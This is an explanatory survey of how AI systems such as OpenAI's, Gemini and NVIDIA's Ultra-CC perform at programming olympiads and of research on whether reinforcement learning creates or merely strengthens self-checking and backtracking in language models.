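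### OpenAI at the IOI, the ICPC and AtCoder

At IOI 2025, OpenAI's system scored 533.29 of 600 points and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. OpenAI did not train a model for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The system used several general-purpose models, the strongest of which had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A light scaffold used another model and a basic heuristic to choose the submissions. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that by the following year the model alone could outperform any scaffold the team built.

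A light scaffold can still use a lot of compute. A few lines of code can sample 10,000 programs and ask a model to pick 50 of them. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the compute budget or the method behind its score. It is therefore unclear how much of the result came from sampling.

In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, one more than the best human team. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the system chose its answers with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model decided which ones to submit. They could compile and test programs in a sandbox without internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's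 top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 supplied the correct programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the hardest one, which GPT-5 had struggled with.

Rohaninejad's statement rules out a harness built for this contest. But unless the two models organised themselves, which OpenAI doesn't claim, someone decided that both would write programs and one would select among them. That division of work is a hand-designed strategy, though much simpler than o1-ioi's.

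The system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. If 60% of the candidates for each of the 11 problems had been correct, picking at random would have had a 0.4% chance of getting all 11 right on the first submission. If 95% had been correct, the chance would have been 57%. So either almost every candidate was correct or the experimental model was good at choosing. OpenAI has not published the number of candidates or the share that were correct, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

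The Japanese contest site AtCoder holds an annual final with two divisions. Contestants in the heuristic division try to get the best score they can on an open-ended task, while those in the algorithm division have to solve difficult problems exactly and efficiently. In 2025, an OpenAI model led the heuristic division for most of its ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

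In 2026, OpenAI won both the heuristic contest and the algorithm contest. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem they expected to suit humans, but Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the seven-hour algorithm contest, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300. This was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored.

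During the livestream, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to scale test-time compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that in earlier contests the system had typically solved all the problems in under an hour. This time, two problems were still unsolved after two hours and several attempts. The system solved one after about three hours and the other later. Extra test-time compute therefore seems to have mattered on the hardest problems, though it is unclear whether the system used it for longer chains of thought, more samples or repairs to failed programs.

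Minaiev also said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. This suggests that a better model accounts for much of the progress, but he didn't say whether the harness had also changed. OpenAI was still using a harness almost a year after Brown's prediction, but Minaiev describes it as a way to supply compute and doesn't mention it including any instructions for solving or checking a problem.

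### Agents that work in parallel

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the same ICPC finals in a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams. It solved eight within 45 minutes. The ten included a problem that no university team solved, about routing liquid through a network of ducts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not validate the system that produced them.

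Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests in a terminal, and improve their solutions based on all the attempts. In ordinary repeated sampling, no attempt benefits from another. Here, if one agent finds the right idea but makes a programming mistake, another can use the idea and avoid the mistake. But the agents can also all adopt the same wrong idea, which independent attempts are less likely to do.

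Lin and Cheng credit several advances, including new reinforcement learning techniques and "parallel thinking". They don't say whether engineers fixed the number of agents and how those agents share attempts, or whether the model learned to organise this itself.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that learns through reinforcement learning to divide a task among sub-agents working in parallel. The sub-agents' weights stay fixed during this training, and nobody defines their roles or the workflow in advance. But the main agent tended to fall back on doing everything alone, so Moonshot added a reward for starting sub-agents and reduced it to zero as training went on. The model learned how to divide a task, but its preference for working in parallel came partly from a hand-designed reward. Moonshot demonstrated the method mainly on web research,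 so the result is weak evidence about programming contests.

### GenCluster and the value of a model's judgement

GenCluster, a scaffold that NVIDIA published in October 2025, keeps most of o1-ioi's procedure, including separate prompts for subtasks, generated test inputs and clustering by output.

The main change is how the scaffold ranks the clusters. It takes the program with the longest chain of thought from each cluster and enters it in a tournament, where every program plays ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the model compares the two programs and picks a winner. The scaffold varies which program comes first in the prompt, because models can favour a position regardless of content. It ranks the clusters by their number of wins.

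NVIDIA's researchers compared this with simpler ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem. They drew every choice from the same pool of 5,000 programs per subtask by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| How the scaffold chose submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest chains of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs matched the most other programs | 314.22 |
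| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain from each cluster | 446.75 |

Choosing programs by cluster size did no better than choosing at random, probably because correct programs are rare on IOI problems and wrong ones can produce the same outputs. Using the model's own comparisons raised the score by more than 90 points over the best rule without them. The last score comes from a single run, so small differences in the table may be luck, but this one is large. OpenAI moved in the same direction at IOI 2025 and the ICPC, where a model also helped choose the submissions.

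The scaffold for o3 submitted the 50 samples that had used the most compute. With gpt-oss-120b, a similar rule, choosing the longest chains, did worse than random selection. Length did help in choosing among programs that already behaved alike, perhaps because those programs differed less in approach.

GenCluster needs a lot of compute. It generated 195,000 programs for 39 subtasks, using about 7.3 billion tokens, or some 37,000 per program. The tournament to choose among them used another 7.3 billion. Even then, the best program was outside the 50 highest-ranked clusters on 4 subtasks, and the subtasks of one problem have to share its 50 submissions.

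### GenCorrect, round by round

Ficek and colleagues replaced most of this with GenCorrect, a scaffold that learns from the scores of its earlier submissions. For each IOI problem it goes through five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs and the scaffold compiles them. In the first round, the model sees only the problem statement and chooses one subtask to aim for.
2. The scaffold selects 10 programs that differ from one another as much as possible.
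3. It submits them and receives their subtask scores.
4. It updates its record of the best score so far on every subtask.
5. It writes a new prompt with these best scores and a few earlier programs. It picks the programs for their total score or for their results on subtasks that still have points left.

In later rounds, the prompt tells the model to choose one unfinished subtask, preferably the one with the most points still available, and allows it to ignore the earlier programs and start again. Ficek and colleagues describe the model as deciding which subtask to work on, but the prompt guides that decision quite strongly.

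To select diverse programs, the scaffold measures how similar two programs are by comparing short sequences of consecutive tokens in their code. It begins a set S with the program that ranks highest on a simple quality score. It then repeatedly adds the program c with the largest value of

min over z in S of [1 − sim(c, z)]

where sim(c, z) is the similarity between c and a program z already in the set. The formula gives the distance from c to its nearest neighbour in S, so each new program is as far as possible from everything chosen so far.

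Suppose S contains only program A, and programs B, C and D have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 to A. Their distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, so the scaffold adds C. If D has a similarity of 0.95 to C, its distance to the set falls to 0.05. B has little similarity to C, so its distance stays at 0.1 and the scaffold adds B next, even though D is less similar to A.

Once S has 10 members, the scaffold assigns every other program to the member it most resembles, then submits the program with the highest quality score from each of the 10 resulting clusters.

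These rules compare the text of programs, while o1-ioi and GenCluster compared what the programs did. Two programs can look different and use the same wrong algorithm, or differ by one symbol and give different answers. The quality score checks that the program compiles and looks complete, then favours longer code, so it doesn't estimate correctness either. It also rewards a main function and input and output commands, although the IOI prompt tells the model to leave them out.

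GenCorrect therefore gets its information about correctness mainly from the grading system. The scores below are out of 600 for two NVIDIA models, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC with 550 billion:

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | not done |
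| GenCorrect after one round | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect after five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Submitting all of 200 independent samples | 461 | 505 |

GenCorrect raised Nano-CC's score by 177 points, slightly more than the 161 points the model had gained from all its additional training. The comparison somewhat favors GenCorrect, because 50 submissions can collect points on different subtasks, which a single attempt can't do.

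The first round shows how weak the selection rule is. Ten programs chosen from Nano-CC's 200 scored 360.6, about 100 points less than all 200 would have scored. For Ultra-CC, the gap was about 160 points. After five rounds, both models scored roughly what they would have by submitting 200 samples, but with only 50 submissions.

Feedback probably explains much of that recovery, but five rounds also give the scaffold five times as many programs and submissions as one round. Ficek and colleagues don't report a run in which the model writes the same number of programs without seeing earlier scores, so the effect of feedback alone is unknown. On the ICPC problems, where graders reveal only whether a program passed, the gains were small and soon stopped, which hints that more detailed feedback helps. Nano-CC went from 8.6 to 9.4 solved problems on average, and Ultra-CC from 9.0 to 9.6.

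GenCorrect also wrote far fewer programs than GenCluster, at most 6,000 for the six IOI problems compared with 195,000, and Nano-CC still scored about 20 points more. Part of this may be due to the model, since gpt-oss-120b averaged about 244 points with one attempt per problem and Nano-CC 291.

### Most of the single-attempt gain came from imitation

Supervised fine-tuning was responsible for about 93% of Nano-CC's improvement with one attempt on IOI problems. The pattern was similar on the ICPC problems and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of olympiad-level programming problems:

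| Benchmark | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 46.7% | 48.5% |
| ICPC 2025 | 16.9% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 71.6% |

The two stages differed greatly in size, which weakens the apparent evidence against OpenAI's emphasis on reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning made three passes through 1.2 million worked solutions. The researchers kept the reinforcement learning checkpoint from step 39, and each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 40,000 rollouts. Those steps covered 2,496 problems, less than one full pass through the training set of 2,847.

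The worked solutions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-AI has used reinforcement learning for its reasoning models since R1, so fine-tuning on this model's solutions very likely passed on habits that reinforcement learning had strengthened or produced in the teacher. When Ficek and colleagues instead trained Ultra-CC on solutions from GLM-5.2, a stronger model, its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 was 59.4%, up from 50.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions. Both versions scored below their teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (55.3%) and GLM-5.2 (66.0%).

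Ultra-CC had no reinforcement learning on programming in this project, but NVIDIA had already trained its starting checkpoint by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ultra-CC's results therefore also can't show what fine-tuning achieves in a model without such training.

In another experiment, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to Nano-CC's starting model. After 30 steps, its IOI score had risen from 21.7% to 24.9%. When a strong teacher was available, imitation was the better use of a small training budget. But 30 steps are too few to show what a long run would achieve, and a laboratory that wants to surpass the best existing model has no stronger model to imitate.

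The scaffold prompts GenCorrect to refine earlier programs, and the fine-tuning data contained demonstrations of this, so neither the scaffold claim nor the training-example claim holds for this behavior. It is unclear how much the demonstrations helped, because the researchers didn't train a version without them.

### IOI 2026

For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a specially adapted Ultra-CC during the contest, before the problems were public. It had the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 points, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms Xu's score. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

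The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. It used up to 760 GPUs at once, so comparing it with a contestant at one computer is fair in time and submissions but not in computing power. How the system compares with the best human also depends on the problems. On the 2025 set, the general version of Ultra-CC scored 502.0, far below the top contestant's 591.23. The gold threshold fell by 77 points from 2025 to 2026, which suggests that contestants found the 2026 problems harder.

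Among other changes for the live run, the researchers made the model 3.7 times as fast by storing its weights in a compressed four-bit format and changing how it generated text. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. On hard problems, the extra attempts can more than make up for this loss, provided the scaffold can find a correct one. If compression lowers the chance of success from 1% to 0.8% per attempt, 370 compressed attempts include a correct one about 95% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 uncompressed attempts.

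They also brought back part of the older method. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, along with generators and validators for test inputs. The scaffold ran the programs on 100 valid inputs. The model then wrote a scoring script based on the subtasks, which the scaffold used to choose the final ten submissions. People designed this sequence, and the model wrote the problem-specific parts.

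The changes probably didn't help much. After the contest, the researchers ran the standard five-round pipeline five times, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The live score was well within that range and only 13.7 points above the average. The lowest of the five runs would have finished just behind Xu.

### Which parts of the scaffold have shrunk

Contest-specific knowledge has shrunk more than any other part of hand-designed search. o1-ioi had a prompt for each subtask and penalties that engineers had tuned on earlier IOI problems. OpenAI's 2025 systems reportedly needed no comparable tuning. GenCorrect gives the model the whole problem, though it still depends on IOI subtask scores. Systems have also moved from hand-written formulas towards a model's judgement when choosing submissions, and GenCluster's ablation suggests that this change helped. NVIDIA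 still used generated tests in the last round of its live run at IOI 2026.

The strongest systems still use the simpler parts of hand-designed search. People decide how many attempts the model makes, give it a place to run code, and determine what information passes from one attempt to another. Kimi K2.5 suggests that training can take over some of these decisions. For now, the outer loop matters most on problems at the limit of what a model can do. OpenAI's system needed one submission for each of 11 ICPC problems and nine for the remaining one, and at AtCoder it solved three problems quickly and worked for hours on the other two.

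## Where do self-checking and backtracking come from?

Researchers have found that many base models already check and revise their work occasionally, and that reinforcement learning can make these habits more common. There is far less evidence that it can produce a habit in a model that never had it. Several companies publish the weights of their base models, so researchers can compare a model before and after training, or change what a model reads and then train it again. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often o3's base model tested its own work before reinforcement learning.

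### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek-AI built R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would limit what the model explored. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but didn't suggest a method or ask it to reflect. Automatic checks of the model's final answers and programs determined its reward for correctness.

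During training, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The training curve in *DeepSeek-R1* jumps at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length. A higher limit lets long attempts reach an answer and earn a reward, though it doesn't force a model to write more. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore slightly overstate their case when they attribute the growth entirely to "intrinsic adaptation" in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work published in Nature.

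The Nature paper reports a higher final score on AIME 2024 than the first version of the paper from January 2025:

| R1-Zero's result | January 2025 | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, before training | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| AIME 2024, after training, one attempt | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2024, after training, majority vote | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 95.9% |
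| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,444 |

Since only some of the scores changed, DeepSeek-AI may have repeated those evaluations or used a later checkpoint for them. The difference on AIME is about two problems out of 30, and accuracy rose by more than 55 percentage points in both versions.

In the best-known example of R1-Zero's reasoning, an intermediate version of the model is asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

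Going back makes sense here because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. The fourth-degree equation has four real solutions that add up to 0, but only (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 solves the original equation. A model that didn't check for false solutions would answer 0. The excerpt ends before R1-Zero gives an answer, and its second attempt starts with the same squaring as the first, so it's unclear whether the model avoided this mistake.

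Guo and colleagues also report a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training, and write that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically". But the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may already have learned these behaviors from its own training data. According to a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, that data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and some of its web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI says it didn't include these answers on purpose. It suggests that training on this data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

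R1-Zero therefore fits the training-example claim only if one counts examples in fine-tuning and ignores what the base model had read.

### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether base models already show self-reflection before reinforcement learning. They gave 500 questions from MATH to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found self-reflection in nearly all of them. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. A less clear example is an answer in which the word "Aha!" introduces a new idea but corrects nothing.

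Such cases are hard to count, because words like "wait" often appear where the model isn't reconsidering anything. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for narrower phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response, and combined the two methods to remove false positives. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses to it contained self-reflection, which makes self-reflection look more common than it is in single responses. If 3% of responses contained it, about 22% of questions would count.

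R1-Zero's base model already self-reflects, though less often than the trained model, so reinforcement learning didn't introduce the behavior.

More reflection doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Although the comparison is between responses to the same question, the model may reflect mainly when an attempt has already gone wrong. Reflection could then correct some attempts even if reflective responses are no more accurate on average. Liu and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reflection helped during training by leading the model to solutions it would otherwise have missed.

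### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Many people took R1-Zero's growing responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues point out that part of such growth can come from the training objective. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, they write GRPO's objective for one question as

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ]

As before, G is the number of rollouts and Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is token t's new probability divided by its old one, and ε sets the clipping limit. The problem comes from the term 1/|oᵢ|, where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i.

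Because of this term, each rollout's advantage is divided equally among its tokens. In the earlier group of 16 rollouts with 4 correct, a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. If it has 1,000 tokens, each token gets −0.00058. If it has 10,000 tokens, each gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer less than those of a short one. Among correct answers, it favours the short ones. A model that can't solve a problem can reduce its penalty per token by writing more.

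Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length and also drops the division by the standard deviation. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of similar training in many open models, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Under either rule, tokens from equally wrong answers in the same group get the same weight, however long the answers are.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, responses grew longer with both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks. So some of the growth accompanied real learning, and some came from the extra term. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of Proximal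 Policy Optimization that they checked, although it isn't part of the algorithm.

The bias's contribution to R1-Zero is less clear. On the 500 MATH questions, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, whereas the bias alone should have lengthened wrong answers more. This comparison doesn't isolate the bias, because R1-Zero also solves harder questions than the base model, and those need longer answers. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the whole response and shows no division by response length, so it doesn't settle whether the training had this bias.

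### Qwen and Llama on Countdown

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing habits, it should do more for a model that already has useful ones. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

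In one experiment, two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy improved. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only about 30%.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' responses. The examples here use the game above:

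- Verification means checking a result, such as noting that 30 + 3 is 33, one more than the target.
- Backtracking means giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate target, such as first making 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
- Backward chaining means working back from the target, for example by noting that 32 is 4 × 8, so an 8 would be useful.

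Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen verified and backtracked more often as training improved its accuracy, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found a solution. A count of these remarks would fall even though the model was still searching and checking. Studies that look for words like "wait" or "recheck" can also miss checking that continues without those words.

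### Priming a model with examples

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that these behaviours caused Qwen's progress. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly. They briefly fine-tuned the models on worked Countdown problems, a step they call priming, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the examples and told it which behaviours to include.

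In further experiments, they trained Llama on more mathematical text before reinforcement learning. Together, the experiments gave these results:

| Llama's preparation before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one full of placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
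| Examples with the same behaviours but wrong answers | As good as with correct answers |
| More mathematical text, rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| More mathematical text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

The placeholder examples were as long as those with all four behaviours, so training on long responses wasn't enough. Training on an empty chain of thought even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

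The result with wrong answers is surprising, but it fits how reinforcement learning works. Reinforcement learning corrects a model that reaches wrong answers, as long as some of its attempts succeed, but it can't strengthen backtracking if no attempt backtracks. Training on examples that backtrack introduces the behaviour, even if those examples fail. The reward then reinforces the attempts in which backtracking leads to a correct answer.

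In the Llama model that had seen examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But when the examples combined backtracking with only subgoal setting or only backward chaining, the behaviour paired with backtracking persisted. Whether a behaviour persists through training therefore depends partly on which others are available.

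For the additional text, Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the behaviours. Qwen-2.5-32B then rewrote both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. The sets had the same size and format, so neither size nor format explains the different results. The documents could still differ in other ways, such as difficulty, and pages that explain how to correct a mistake may also explain their subject more carefully.

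These experiments are good evidence that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning affects what it learns. Gandhi and colleagues go further and call certain behaviours necessary for using longer reasoning well. That is harder to establish from 250 training steps with four attempts per problem, because Llama might have picked up the behaviours in a longer run. The reinforcement learning also used only Countdown, where a model can check an attempt by comparing one number with the target. Backtracking may help less on tasks where mistakes are harder to notice.

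### What the model read before training

The habits that gave Qwen its head start may come from its training data. Qwen's developers trained the Qwen2.5-Math models partly on question-and-answer data from chat models, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 base models in general learned from complete questions and answers. These base models answer questions readily even without a prompt that tells them to, unlike a model that has learned only to continue text. If Liu and colleagues are right, a "base" model can already have had something close to supervised fine-tuning.

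The prompt can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 0.0% with DeepSeek-AI's prompt, and 26.5% with the prompt Liu and colleagues used in their main training run. Reinforcement learning in that run raised the average from 26.5% to 51.4%, but almost half of this gain of about 25 points only recovered accuracy the model had lost because of the prompt.

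Liu and colleagues also changed what Llama-3.2-3B had read. They took a published version that had already had extra training on mathematical web text, and made another by training it further on mathematical questions and answers. They then applied reinforcement learning to the original model and to both of these versions. The average scores on the same five benchmarks were:

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
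|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With more mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With questions and answers as well | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The version that started with the lowest score, 0.1%, finished with the highest. Its initial score evidently didn't reflect what it had learned from the questions and answers, perhaps because the prompt didn't suit it. A base model can therefore have useful abilities that don't show up when it is tested with the wrong prompt.

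All of these experiments start from models pretrained on large amounts of text that the researchers couldn't inspect. *Echo Chamber* (2025) avoids this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers mixed general mathematical text with question-and-answer datasets in different proportions, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Reinforcement learning then amplified one kind of output from the mixture and suppressed the others.

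A small advantage can be enough to make a style dominant. Suppose a model writes 20% of its answers in one style, and each training update raises the odds of that style by 5%. After 100 updates, the model uses it for about 97% of its answers. Someone who saw only the trained model might think that reinforcement learning had created the style, even though it was already in the training text.

*Echo Chamber* also found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, improved results on two harder sets, MATH and, to a lesser extent, AIME. Strengthening abilities a model already had can therefore help with problems that weren't in the training. The paper's models are far smaller than R1-Zero, so larger ones may behave differently.

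### Strengthening a habit or discovering one

To show that a model discovered a strategy, researchers would need to know that its pretraining text contained no examples of the strategy. They would also need to sample the base model many times, with a suitable prompt, and find that it never used the strategy. If the strategy then appeared during reinforcement learning, they could repeat the experiment with a few examples added to the pretraining text to test their effect.

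Each existing study does part of this. R1-Zero's base model had reasoning traces in its training data, so it fails the first condition. Gandhi and colleagues added examples of backtracking, but they couldn't remove those already in Llama's training data. *Echo Chamber* controls all of the training text, but its main finding is that reinforcement learning amplified something already in that text.

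Sampling alone can't easily rule out a rare behaviour. If a behaviour is missing from n independent samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 40,000 samples, that limit is 0.0075%. At that rate, a training run with a million rollouts could still contain about 75 examples, and reinforcement learning might build on them.

A model can also learn a new strategy by combining steps it could already do. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using invented notation for algebraic operations. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it solves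 the problem 17% of the time. Training can therefore make a seemingly impossible problem solvable just by improving steps the model could already do.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the product of the success rates on the individual steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They count solving the whole problem as a new capability, but considering where the steps came from, it could equally be described as strengthening old ones. The experiments also control for pretraining data less well than the invented notation suggests, because the notation represents familiar structures such as the integers, and one of the four sets of problems is based on Rubik's Cube.

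The same arithmetic applies to checking a fast program against a slow one. The model has to write the slow program, generate small inputs, compare the outputs and act on any difference. If a base model took each of these steps 10% of the time after completing the one before, it would complete the check in one attempt in 10,000. At 70% per step, it would do so in 24% of attempts. Researchers who sampled the base model 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of never seeing the check, and might conclude that reinforcement learning had created it.

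However, Wang and colleagues rewarded their models for each step, while a contest problem usually rewards only the final program. A slow program that the model never compares with anything would earn no reward, unless the problem gives partial credit for small inputs, as IOI subtasks do. Reinforcement learning could therefore combine existing habits into the check more easily if some of them are useful on their own.

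R1-Zero couldn't run code while it worked. Graders ran its programs only after it had finished, so any checking took place in its written reasoning. The other experiments also concern written reasoning about mathematics, so they are indirect evidence about o3. A more direct test would be to give an open model a code interpreter during reinforcement learning and track how often it compares two programs as training progresses. Blocking those comparisons after training would show how much they contribute to the model's score.

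## Does reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its base model could not?

Reinforcement learning raises the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt, but that score alone doesn't show whether training enabled the model to solve new problems or made it reliable on problems that its base model already solved occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to tell these possibilities apart by giving both models many attempts at each problem. If the trained model wins at pass@1 but the base model catches up at large k, training has concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already reach. If the trained model keeps its lead, it solves problems that the base model can't solve in that many attempts.

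### How the less accurate model can overtake

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, the model solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Their pass@k scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60.0% |

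The trained model is more than five times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each model has nine or more attempts at each problem.

Training can produce such losses because it maximises average reward, which can rise even as the model gets worse at particular problems. If the four problems need an unusual method that usually fails on the other six, training will make the model less likely to use it. Wang and colleagues call this capability erosion. In their experiments with invented algebraic notation, Llama and Gemma models lost some operations they had already mastered while improving on ones they were weak at. Qwen models lost much less.

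It is also hard to establish by sampling that a model never solves a problem. If the trained model's success rate on the four problems had fallen to 0.1% instead of zero, its pass@64 would still be only 62.5%, although 5,000 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. A crossing therefore shows that some solutions have become rarer, but not that the model has lost them.

### Crossings in mathematics and programming

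For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with the versions that *SimpleRL-Zoo* had trained with GRPO. They gave the models up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the six benchmarks, and up to 1,024 on two small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC23. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

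The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. Even DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, which training had made strong on AIME 2024, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark and eventually fell behind.

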